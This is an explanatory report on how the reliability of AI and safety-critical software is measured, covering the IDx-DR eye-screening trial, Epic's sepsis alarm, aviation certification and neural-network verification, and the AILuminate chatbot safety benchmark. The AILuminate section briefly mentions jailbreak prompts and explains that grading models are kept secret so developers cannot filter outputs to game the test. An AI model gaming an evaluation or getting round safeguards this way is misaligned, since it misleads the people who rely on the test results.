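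So the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the device catches at least 85% of cases, because the interval around its sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. With 198 sick patients, a device that caught only about 81% of them would have passed the formal test. The evidence on specificity is stronger because the whole interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, lies above 82.5%.

Abràmoff and colleagues also checked what would happen if the software had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a complete expert grading. Sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, which is below 85% but still high enough to rule out 75%.

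### What the numbers mean for 1,000 patients

A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that they have the disease. That depends on the test and also on the *prevalence*, the share of the people tested who have the disease. If the sensitivity is $s$, the specificity is $c$ and the prevalence is $\pi$, the chance that a flagged patient is sick is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

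Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people with a device that has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. At the trial's prevalence of about 24%, 240 of them have the disease. The device flags 209 of these and misses 31. It also flags 68 of the 760 healthy people, so about three in four flagged patients are sick. The proportion drops quickly when the disease is rarer:

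| Prevalence | Sick | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Chance that a flagged patient is sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 240 | 209 | 31 | 68 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 87 | 13 | 81 | 52% |
| 2% | 20 | 17 | 3 | 88 | 16% |

The device is equally good in every row, but at a prevalence of 2%, five out of six alarms are false. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. In the last row, the device is right for 909 people out of 1,000, while a device that cleared everybody would be right for 980 but find no disease.

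The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes. But advanced disease is easier to see than early disease, so sensitivity may be lower in a clinic with milder cases. The trial's own sensitivity figure could also be affected, because the trial enrolled extra patients with high blood sugar. About 32% of them had the disease, compared with about 19% of participants enrolled in the ordinary way. Abràmoff and colleagues did not plan to correct sensitivity for this difference. They found that blood sugar had no significant effect on sensitivity, but with 198 sick patients they could easily have missed a small effect.

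Most of the cases the device missed were among the less serious ones. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs led the experts to judge that their vision was threatened. When the experts also used scans of the retina's thickness, they put 51 people in that group, and the device had flagged 47 of them. The scans revealed swelling that the photographs often did not show.

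### From the laboratory to the clinic

A nearly identical version of the software had earlier missed 3% of cases in a laboratory set of photographs (a sensitivity of 97%). In the trial, the software missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. The laboratory experts had judged the same photographs as the software, so neither could find signs of disease that the photographs didn't show. In the trial, the experts had wider and better pictures, while the software used photographs taken by newly trained staff. The trial also took patients as they came, which left less room for selecting favourable cases.

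Evidence from other settings is mixed. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the standard used to grade the eyes. The threshold was 85%, so the choice of grading standard alone could decide whether the device passed. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a test of a competing device, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme, which found a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy that needs referral.

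The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Even at that scale, ordinary use won't reveal the miss rate. A specialist examines the patients the device flags, which reveals false alarms, but many of the patients it clears won't see a specialist soon. To measure the miss rate, someone also has to examine a sample of the cleared patients.

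An imperfect test can find more disease than a better one that patients don't take. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. Suppose a perfect specialist sees only half the 1,000 patients in the example, at the trial's prevalence. If that half is typical, the specialist finds 120 cases, while the device flags 209 when used on everyone. This is probably the best argument for accepting a sensitivity of 85%, although the flagged patients still have to see a specialist for treatment.

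The result applies only to one disease and one model of camera. Thirteen participants had signs of possible macular degeneration that the device did not flag, and six had a possible sign of glaucoma. In its summary, the FDA warns doctors not to rely on the device for any other disease.

### The sepsis alarm in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the body's organs start to fail. One in three people who die in American hospitals has it, and prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors find it hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict it. The model calculates a score between 0 and 100 from each patient's record and updates it several times an hour. When the score reaches a level the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

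Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers called this the first independent validation. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

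For every 1,000 stays, that works out at 66 cases of sepsis, of which the model caught 22 and missed 44. It also raised 159 false alarms, so only 12% of its alerts were right. Low prevalence accounts for some of this. Even a test with the sensitivity and specificity of IDx-DR would be right in only about 41% of its alerts at the same prevalence.

The researchers also measured the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the value in Michigan was 0.63.

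IDx-DR had to meet a minimum sensitivity that was set before its trial began. Epic recommended an alert score between 5 and 8 for its sepsis model, and a hospital committee in Michigan chose 6. An alert score determines when the alarm goes off, but it doesn't set a minimum share of sepsis cases the alarm must catch.

### Why the figures were so far apart

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician responded to it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its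 analysis but had used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients.

The timing of the alert has an even larger effect. An alert is of little use once the doctor has already started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital system and changed only which of the model's scores they counted:

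| Scores counted | AUROC | Cases caught at an alert score of 6 | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model in the same hospital looks very good in the top row and slightly worse than guessing in the bottom one. This is probably because the model's inputs include things doctors do when they already suspect sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The scores in the bottom row were also based on less information, because they came earlier in the stay. That may partly explain the poor result, but a warning would help most during this period.

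Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* includes Epic's response that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence of better patient outcomes. One such study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that result open to serious bias. The study identified patients from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived.

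Michigan's patients may also have been harder to assess. Epic had developed the model with data from three other health care organisations. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In very sick patients, sepsis may be hard to distinguish from their other conditions.

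The timing results suggest that the move to a new hospital explains only part of the model's failure, since counting different scores changed the AUROC by 0.40 within the same hospital. But the hospital matters too. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original model at four health systems with the same definition of sepsis and the same scoring method. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the highest result was as good as Epic had said.

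### Epic's reply

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan team had set a low score threshold for alerts and had not tuned the model to the hospital. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said a low threshold suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one, which causes fewer false alarms, would suit ordinary doctors and nurses.

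A higher alert score would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which already missed two thirds of cases, would have missed at least as many. It also wouldn't have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the alert score. The point about tuning is better, and Epic built its next version around it.

Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and whom doctors had not treated promptly. An alarm is most valuable for patients like these, but staff would have had to deal with alerts in 6,971 hospital stays to find them, or about 38 stays for each patient.

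### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients before using it. The new model also predicts sepsis by a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays. They looked for the alert score at which the model caught 60% of cases in each health system:

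| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

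The new model beat the old one everywhere, but the alert scores differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had adopted Emory's score of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The 42% in the last row is 60% multiplied by the share of sepsis cases that stayed in the test. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already met the criteria by then. This is reasonable if the aim is to test the model under the conditions Epic specifies. But if a hospital wants to know what share of all its sepsis patients will set off a timely alert, 42% is a better estimate for Michigan than 60%.

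Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, without showing the scores to any doctor. This avoids a problem in the four-system study, where alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. The researchers then scored the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 with a CDC definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality measure. The Medicare-based definition produced the fewest cases, 2,366 compared with 5,832 under Sepsis-3, so fewer of the model's alerts were right under it than under Sepsis-3, despite the higher AUROC.

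The new model seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance under Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions from before doctors recognised sepsis, as marked by orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. However, when they counted only predictions from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

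A sepsis model may predict the official onset accurately and still warn too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The new model's typical warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before that point, at the alert threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms. The clinicians judged only eight cases, however, and sepsis is easier to recognize in a case description than on a busy ward.

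In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, and that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new one.

A hospital can find out fairly quickly how well its own copy of the alarm works. To estimate a sensitivity of around 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 370 cases of sepsis. Michigan had 1,345 in the four months of the study by Wong and colleagues, so about five weeks would have been enough. The hospital also needs staff who can do the analysis, and they must agree on a definition of sepsis and a cut-off time before they start.

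### How the US regulator sets thresholds

FDA authorized IDx-DR through De Novo, its procedure for new kinds of device with no close predecessor on the market. The decision created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device". FDA added the category to federal regulations with *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022), along with its *special controls*, the requirements that every device in the category must meet.

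The special controls specify what the maker must measure but set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The maker must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, each with a confidence interval, from tests under the expected conditions of use. It must also measure how much the results vary between cameras and between operators, and provide a training programme. The 85% and 82.5% thresholds were set for the IDx-DR trial and do not bind other makers.

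Makers of later devices can use a shorter procedure, 510(k), in which they show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA's *TPLC* database lists 510(k) clearances for eye-screening products from AEYE Health and from Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR. AEYE's device, cleared in November 2022, has the same purpose and uses the same camera as IDx-DR, according to the record that Innolitics reproduces.

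Because the special controls set no minimum, two devices in the category can have different thresholds. In the example of 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 24%, a device that just met the IDx-DR thresholds would miss 36 cases and raise 133 false alarms. If FDA accepted thresholds of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity from another maker, a device that just met them would miss 48 cases and raise 76 false alarms. Either choice is defensible, but a patient could not know that "FDA-cleared" allowed 12 more missed cases per 1,000 patients in one clinic than in another.

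The maker normally proposes the threshold and has to justify it to FDA. *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (Shrestha, 2025), a commercial guide by a consultant who helps companies through the process, suggests starting at 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Companies can then support their choice with the special controls, an earlier device or the medical literature. If only the earlier device's results are available, Shrestha's rule of thumb is to subtract 10 percentage points and round to the nearest 5, which gives 75% for the sensitivity of IDx-DR. The guide has no official standing, and FDA can demand a higher figure. Still, a company that follows it starts from what an earlier product achieved and may never ask how many missed cases patients should accept.

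Updates need their own rules because a new version may perform differently from the one in the trial. In 2018 IDx had to give FDA a protocol stating how large a change to the software would require a new submission. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed a maker to agree on a *predetermined change control plan* with FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass and the performance it must reach. An update that stays within the plan does not need a new submission.

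Epic's original sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorization, so no regulator had agreed on a threshold for it or on a plan for changing it. The second version would be awkward to fit into either procedure because every hospital trains its own copy, and the copies differ enough that a score of 14 in Michigan corresponds to a score of 37 in Atlanta. A trial of one copy would provide little evidence about the others unless the plan also required each hospital to test its own.

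## Aircraft: a failure rate too small to test for

A hospital can measure how well its sepsis alarm works in about five weeks because sepsis is common. The maker of an airliner has to show that certain failures will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aviation regulators check how developers wrote the software rather than measuring its failure rate. So aviation is not an example of testing software against a tiny failure rate, though people who want numerical limits for AI often cite it as one because airliners have a very good safety record.

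### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure comes from the Concorde programme. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They wanted the systems on a new aircraft to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. To check that total, they would have had to add up every hazard on the aircraft, which was impractical. They therefore assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

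$$\frac{1}{10^6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10^9}$$

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts this history and still uses the number. In the older European guidance, JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, the Joint Aviation Authorities wrote that they had assumed the 100 "arbitrarily".

The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic *failure condition*, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the aircraft as a whole. Milder failures may happen more often:

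| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Airlines fly so much that even a one-in-a-billion failure rate matters. Littlewood and Strigini note that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure at that rate in one critical system has about a 10% chance of happening at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

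Engineers can show that hardware meets the limit without testing anything for a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if its main pump and its backup pump both fail. If the main pump fails once in a million flight hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup is already broken undetected, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can measure these two figures separately and multiply them. This works only if the pumps fail independently, so the FAA also asks engineers to look for common causes, such as a fire that could destroy both. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

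### From the aircraft to the software

The industry standard ARP4754 describes how to pass these limits down to an aircraft's systems and their hardware and software. The manufacturer lists what the aircraft has to do, such as steer, brake and show the pilots their altitude, and asks what would happen if each function failed. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that a function can fail by doing the wrong thing or acting without a command, as well as by not working. The worst outcome sets the severity. Engineers then divide each function among systems, and each system between hardware and software.

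At that point the hardware gets a failure rate and the software gets a level, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. A second standard, DO-178C, sets out what developers have to do at each level. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, DO-178C's guidance consists of objectives, activities that meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met.

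Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every test to a requirement. They also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a warning sounds when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and its wheels are up. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: low with the wheels up, high with the wheels up, and low with the wheels down. The warning should sound only in the first.

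None of this produces a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The committee behind an earlier edition of the standard looked for a way to set numerical requirements but found no method it trusted enough, according to a passage quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*.

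An online summary from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, shows how the misunderstanding arises. It lists level A beside a failure rate of one in a billion and level B beside one in 10 million. The same table gives 71 objectives for level A and 69 for level B. Level A also requires independent checks on 33 objectives, compared with 21 for level B. These extra precautions are sensible, but nobody has shown that they make software 100 times more reliable.

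### Why testing can't reach the number

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

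The FAA's limit is ten times looser, but by the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that software meets it would still take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once, that would take 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time. Under Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds rule, a tester with no other evidence needs a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance that the next billion will also be failure-free.

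Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten testing time enough, because the frequent bugs show up early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

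The remaining option was to apply the method used for the pumps to software. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, this estimate doesn't hold. Butler and Finelli put the possible range at zero, if the versions always fail on different inputs, to about one failure in 100 hours, if they always fail on the same ones.

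Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs in the 1980s, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. People tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Ruling out shared failures in an aircraft would take as long a test as the one the three versions were meant to avoid. If versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

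Computers have become much faster since then. If 10,000 processors each simulated flights at 1,000 times normal speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible, but point out that the simulator and the program that judges each answer may themselves be wrong. The simulator would have to include situations that occur once in a billion hours, and nobody has a list of those.

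### Whether a good process is enough

Critics and defenders of DO-178C agree that testing can't demonstrate the required failure rate, but they disagree about what to do instead. Littlewood and Strigini described the approach in the earlier edition, DO-178B, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

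Daniels and Tudor think it is a mistake to want a failure rate for software at all. A pump wears out at random, but a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. They describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on the next leap day. More hours of the same kind of testing would have raised confidence in the program without making the fault any more likely to be found.

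This is a good argument against trusting a clean record too much, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. A regulator who approves an aircraft still doesn't know whether a fault remains or whether the aircraft will meet the conditions that trigger it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice is evidence that the software may contain no faults, and that assessors should state how confident they are of this.

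Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if assessors who have studied a design are 95% sure it has no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction of about ten times as many failure-free hours. For a new fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough to start, and each year without a failure then supports flying the next. The people who fly in the early years take a somewhat larger risk.

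The 95% figure is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A method would need 18 successes in a row to reach 95% from its record alone, and confirming each one would take the flying life of a whole fleet. Assessors can also use what they learn from the design itself, but that part is a matter of judgement.

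*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. But that record depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Bloomfield and Rushby class this as a system failure, which can happen even when every component meets its requirements. DO-178C covers whether code meets its requirements, so it offers little protection when the requirements are wrong.

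### Proving something about every input

A neural network fits badly into this process. Its program is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single test may run every line. But the network's behaviour comes from its parameters, which developers can't trace to requirements.

Another way to get strong evidence, for some small networks, is to prove that they never break a given rule. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version of it replaces a very large lookup table with 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the two speeds. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: a gentle or sharp turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

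Guy Katz and colleagues proved several rules about these networks in 2017. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards this one, with both moving fast. These conditions include infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed, so no test could try them all.

The proof is possible because each neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. So a neuron is either on or off, and once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations.

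Suppose a toy network has one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. One neuron computes $\max(0, x)$, another computes $\max(0, -x)$, and the output $y$ is their sum. To prove that $y$ never exceeds 1, we look for an exception. If only the first neuron is on, $y = x$, so an exception would need $x$ to be more than 1, which is outside the range. If only the second is on, $y = -x$, so $x$ would have to be less than $-1$, which is also outside the range. If neither is on, $y = 0$. They can't both be on. These cases prove the limit for every number in the range without running the network.

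With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking them all. It uses the linear equations to look for an exception and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. If it finds an exception, it gives the developers an exact input that breaks the rule, as it did for one network that could give unexpected advice when the aircraft were far apart in altitude. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the rule holds for the whole range.

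Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is *NP-complete*. We can check a proposed exception quickly by running the network, but finding one can be very hard. For any logic puzzle of a certain standard type, we can build a network that has an exception for each solution. A tool that was fast on every network would therefore solve all those puzzles quickly, and no known method does that. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may be much easier.

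The tools have improved a lot since 2017. Levy and Perl's figure of a few thousand neurons is too low as a general limit. In 2022, the yearly contest for these tools, VNN-COMP, added an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and entrants proved some of the rules set for it. The tool α,β-CROWN won the contest every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates upper and lower bounds for each neuron over the whole range of inputs and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

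The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. Some of the rules for the large classifier allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off. The tools can fail on a much smaller network when a rule covers a wide range of inputs. Calculating exactly how often a network breaks a rule is harder still. Levy and Perl report that sampling came within 1% of the exact answer on the ACAS Xu networks in far less time.

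### What a proof needs

A proof about a network needs a rule in mathematical form. "Directly ahead and approaching" is easy to write as limits on five numbers. A car's network should report a pedestrian whenever there is one in the camera's picture, but the picture is a list of perhaps 150,000 brightness values. Nobody can write a formula for which lists show a pedestrian, which is why the car needs a network.

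Researchers prove something narrower instead. For a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian", they prove that the network's output stays the same if every brightness value changes by up to some small amount. This is useful against camera noise and some deliberate tampering, but it doesn't cover a different pedestrian who wears another coat and is half hidden by a bus. To learn how often the network misses such people, a tester still has to sample cases from real streets and count the misses.

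Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only a handful of rules and assume the five input numbers are correct. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may satisfy every rule and still give bad advice. Littlewood and Strigini noted that proofs of ordinary software have the same limit, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

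### Guarding the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can show a learned component to be nearly free of faults, so they recommend designing the system to rely less on it. A simpler program, written and checked in the conventional way, monitors the network and overrides it when the result would be unsafe. For example, a network might choose an aircraft's route to save fuel, while a small conventional program calculates the distance to other aircraft and blocks any turn that would bring two planes too close together.

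The arithmetic is the same as for the pumps. If the network makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one dangerous choice in a million, the combination fails once in a billion hours. About 3,000 failure-free hours would support the claim about the network. The claim about the guard is harder to support, but the guard is small enough for engineers to understand completely. They also have to show that the guard works in the situations where the network fails, because those situations may be difficult for both.

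This works best when the guard has its own reliable source of information. An aircraft can get another aircraft's position by radio. A car usually has to recognise a pedestrian from images or other sensor data, so its guard may need a neural network too, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and networks and dividing the domain of use into small, simple pieces, with conventional guards wherever possible. These measures should help, but they again raise the question of whether the parts fail independently. The guard also needs a safe action to take when it steps in, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight the way a train can stop on its track.

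Regulators disagree about a related question for ordinary software. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not accept a careful development process as the only protection against an error that disables all flight controls. EASA wants some independence between the systems and has promoted separately written software as a way to get it. In 2022 it was still trying to settle the matter with the FAA.

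Rules for machine learning are at an earlier stage. Levy and Perl report that a working group at EUROCAE, a European standards organisation, is working with EASA to develop a way to certify neural networks. In November 2025, EASA published for comment proposed guidance on trustworthy AI systems that assist people or work alongside them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. It recommends an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses. Testing can provide much more of the evidence for these uses, since 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to support the limit for major failures of 1 in 100,000 hours.

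## General-purpose chatbots: a shared safety benchmark and a trial with real users

Driverless cars, eye-screening devices and collision-avoidance networks each have one job, so testers know roughly what to look for. A *general-purpose system*, such as a chatbot, has no defined task. The same model might write a bedtime story and explain a blood test, and its maker can't list in advance everything people will ask of it.

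*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to training. The developer of a task-specific system starts with inputs and correct answers, such as retinal photographs with diagnoses, and trains the system to reproduce the answers. To test it, the developer holds back some examples from training and counts how many the system gets right. The evaluator therefore knows what the system is supposed to do and what inputs it will receive, and another evaluator with the same data should get the same result.

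A language model learns mainly by predicting missing words in a vast amount of text. Testers can score those predictions, but hardly anyone uses a chatbot to fill in blanks, so evaluators instead measure general capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and hope that the results carry over to real work. Wang and colleagues call this link "often quite tenuous". Much of that work also has no single right answer, since two good cover letters for the same job may not share a sentence.

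The ways a model can fail also depend on its use. A story can be unsuitable for a child, a legal draft can cite a case that doesn't exist, and a computer program can contain a security hole. Businesses then adapt the model by giving it standing instructions or by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on their own examples), after which it may behave quite differently on what looks like the same task. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators can't find concrete harms by testing a model apart from its use, and recommend that regulators focus on uses and their consequences.

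Some failures would be unacceptable in almost any use, though. A chatbot shouldn't help anyone make nerve gas, whether it's tutoring students or handling refunds for a shop. A shared test for such failures seems feasible, and one exists.

### What AILuminate tests

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards:

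| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction and high-yield explosives |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content, specialised advice (health, law, finance, elections) |

For each hazard, MLCommons has 2,000 *prompts*, or messages to send to the chatbot, which makes 24,000 in English. Three outside suppliers provided most of them. Half the prompts are a practice set for developers, and the other half are the official test, which MLCommons keeps secret so that nobody can train a chatbot on it. Some prompts are direct requests for something harmful. Others use a simple trick, such as a claim that the user is a safety researcher. Each exchange consists of one prompt and one reply.

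Human graders would be too slow for 12,000 replies per chatbot, so a group of language models decides together whether each reply breaks the rules. To train some of these grading models, MLCommons had three people label each reply in a sample and used the majority verdict. It keeps the grading models secret because a developer who had a copy could use it to filter the chatbot's output and block exactly the replies that the test would mark down.

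Version 1.1 of the test added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Chinese, and counts 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models across the AILuminate family. That family now includes a draft test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts crafted to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Tests for AI agents are still in development.

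### How the replies become a grade

The score $S$ is the percentage of replies that break the rules. For most grades, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

$$S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open licences, and using the worse score.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
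| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies break the rules |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times |
| Poor | At least 3 times |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives results for 15 systems from 2024. It rated none Excellent, four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

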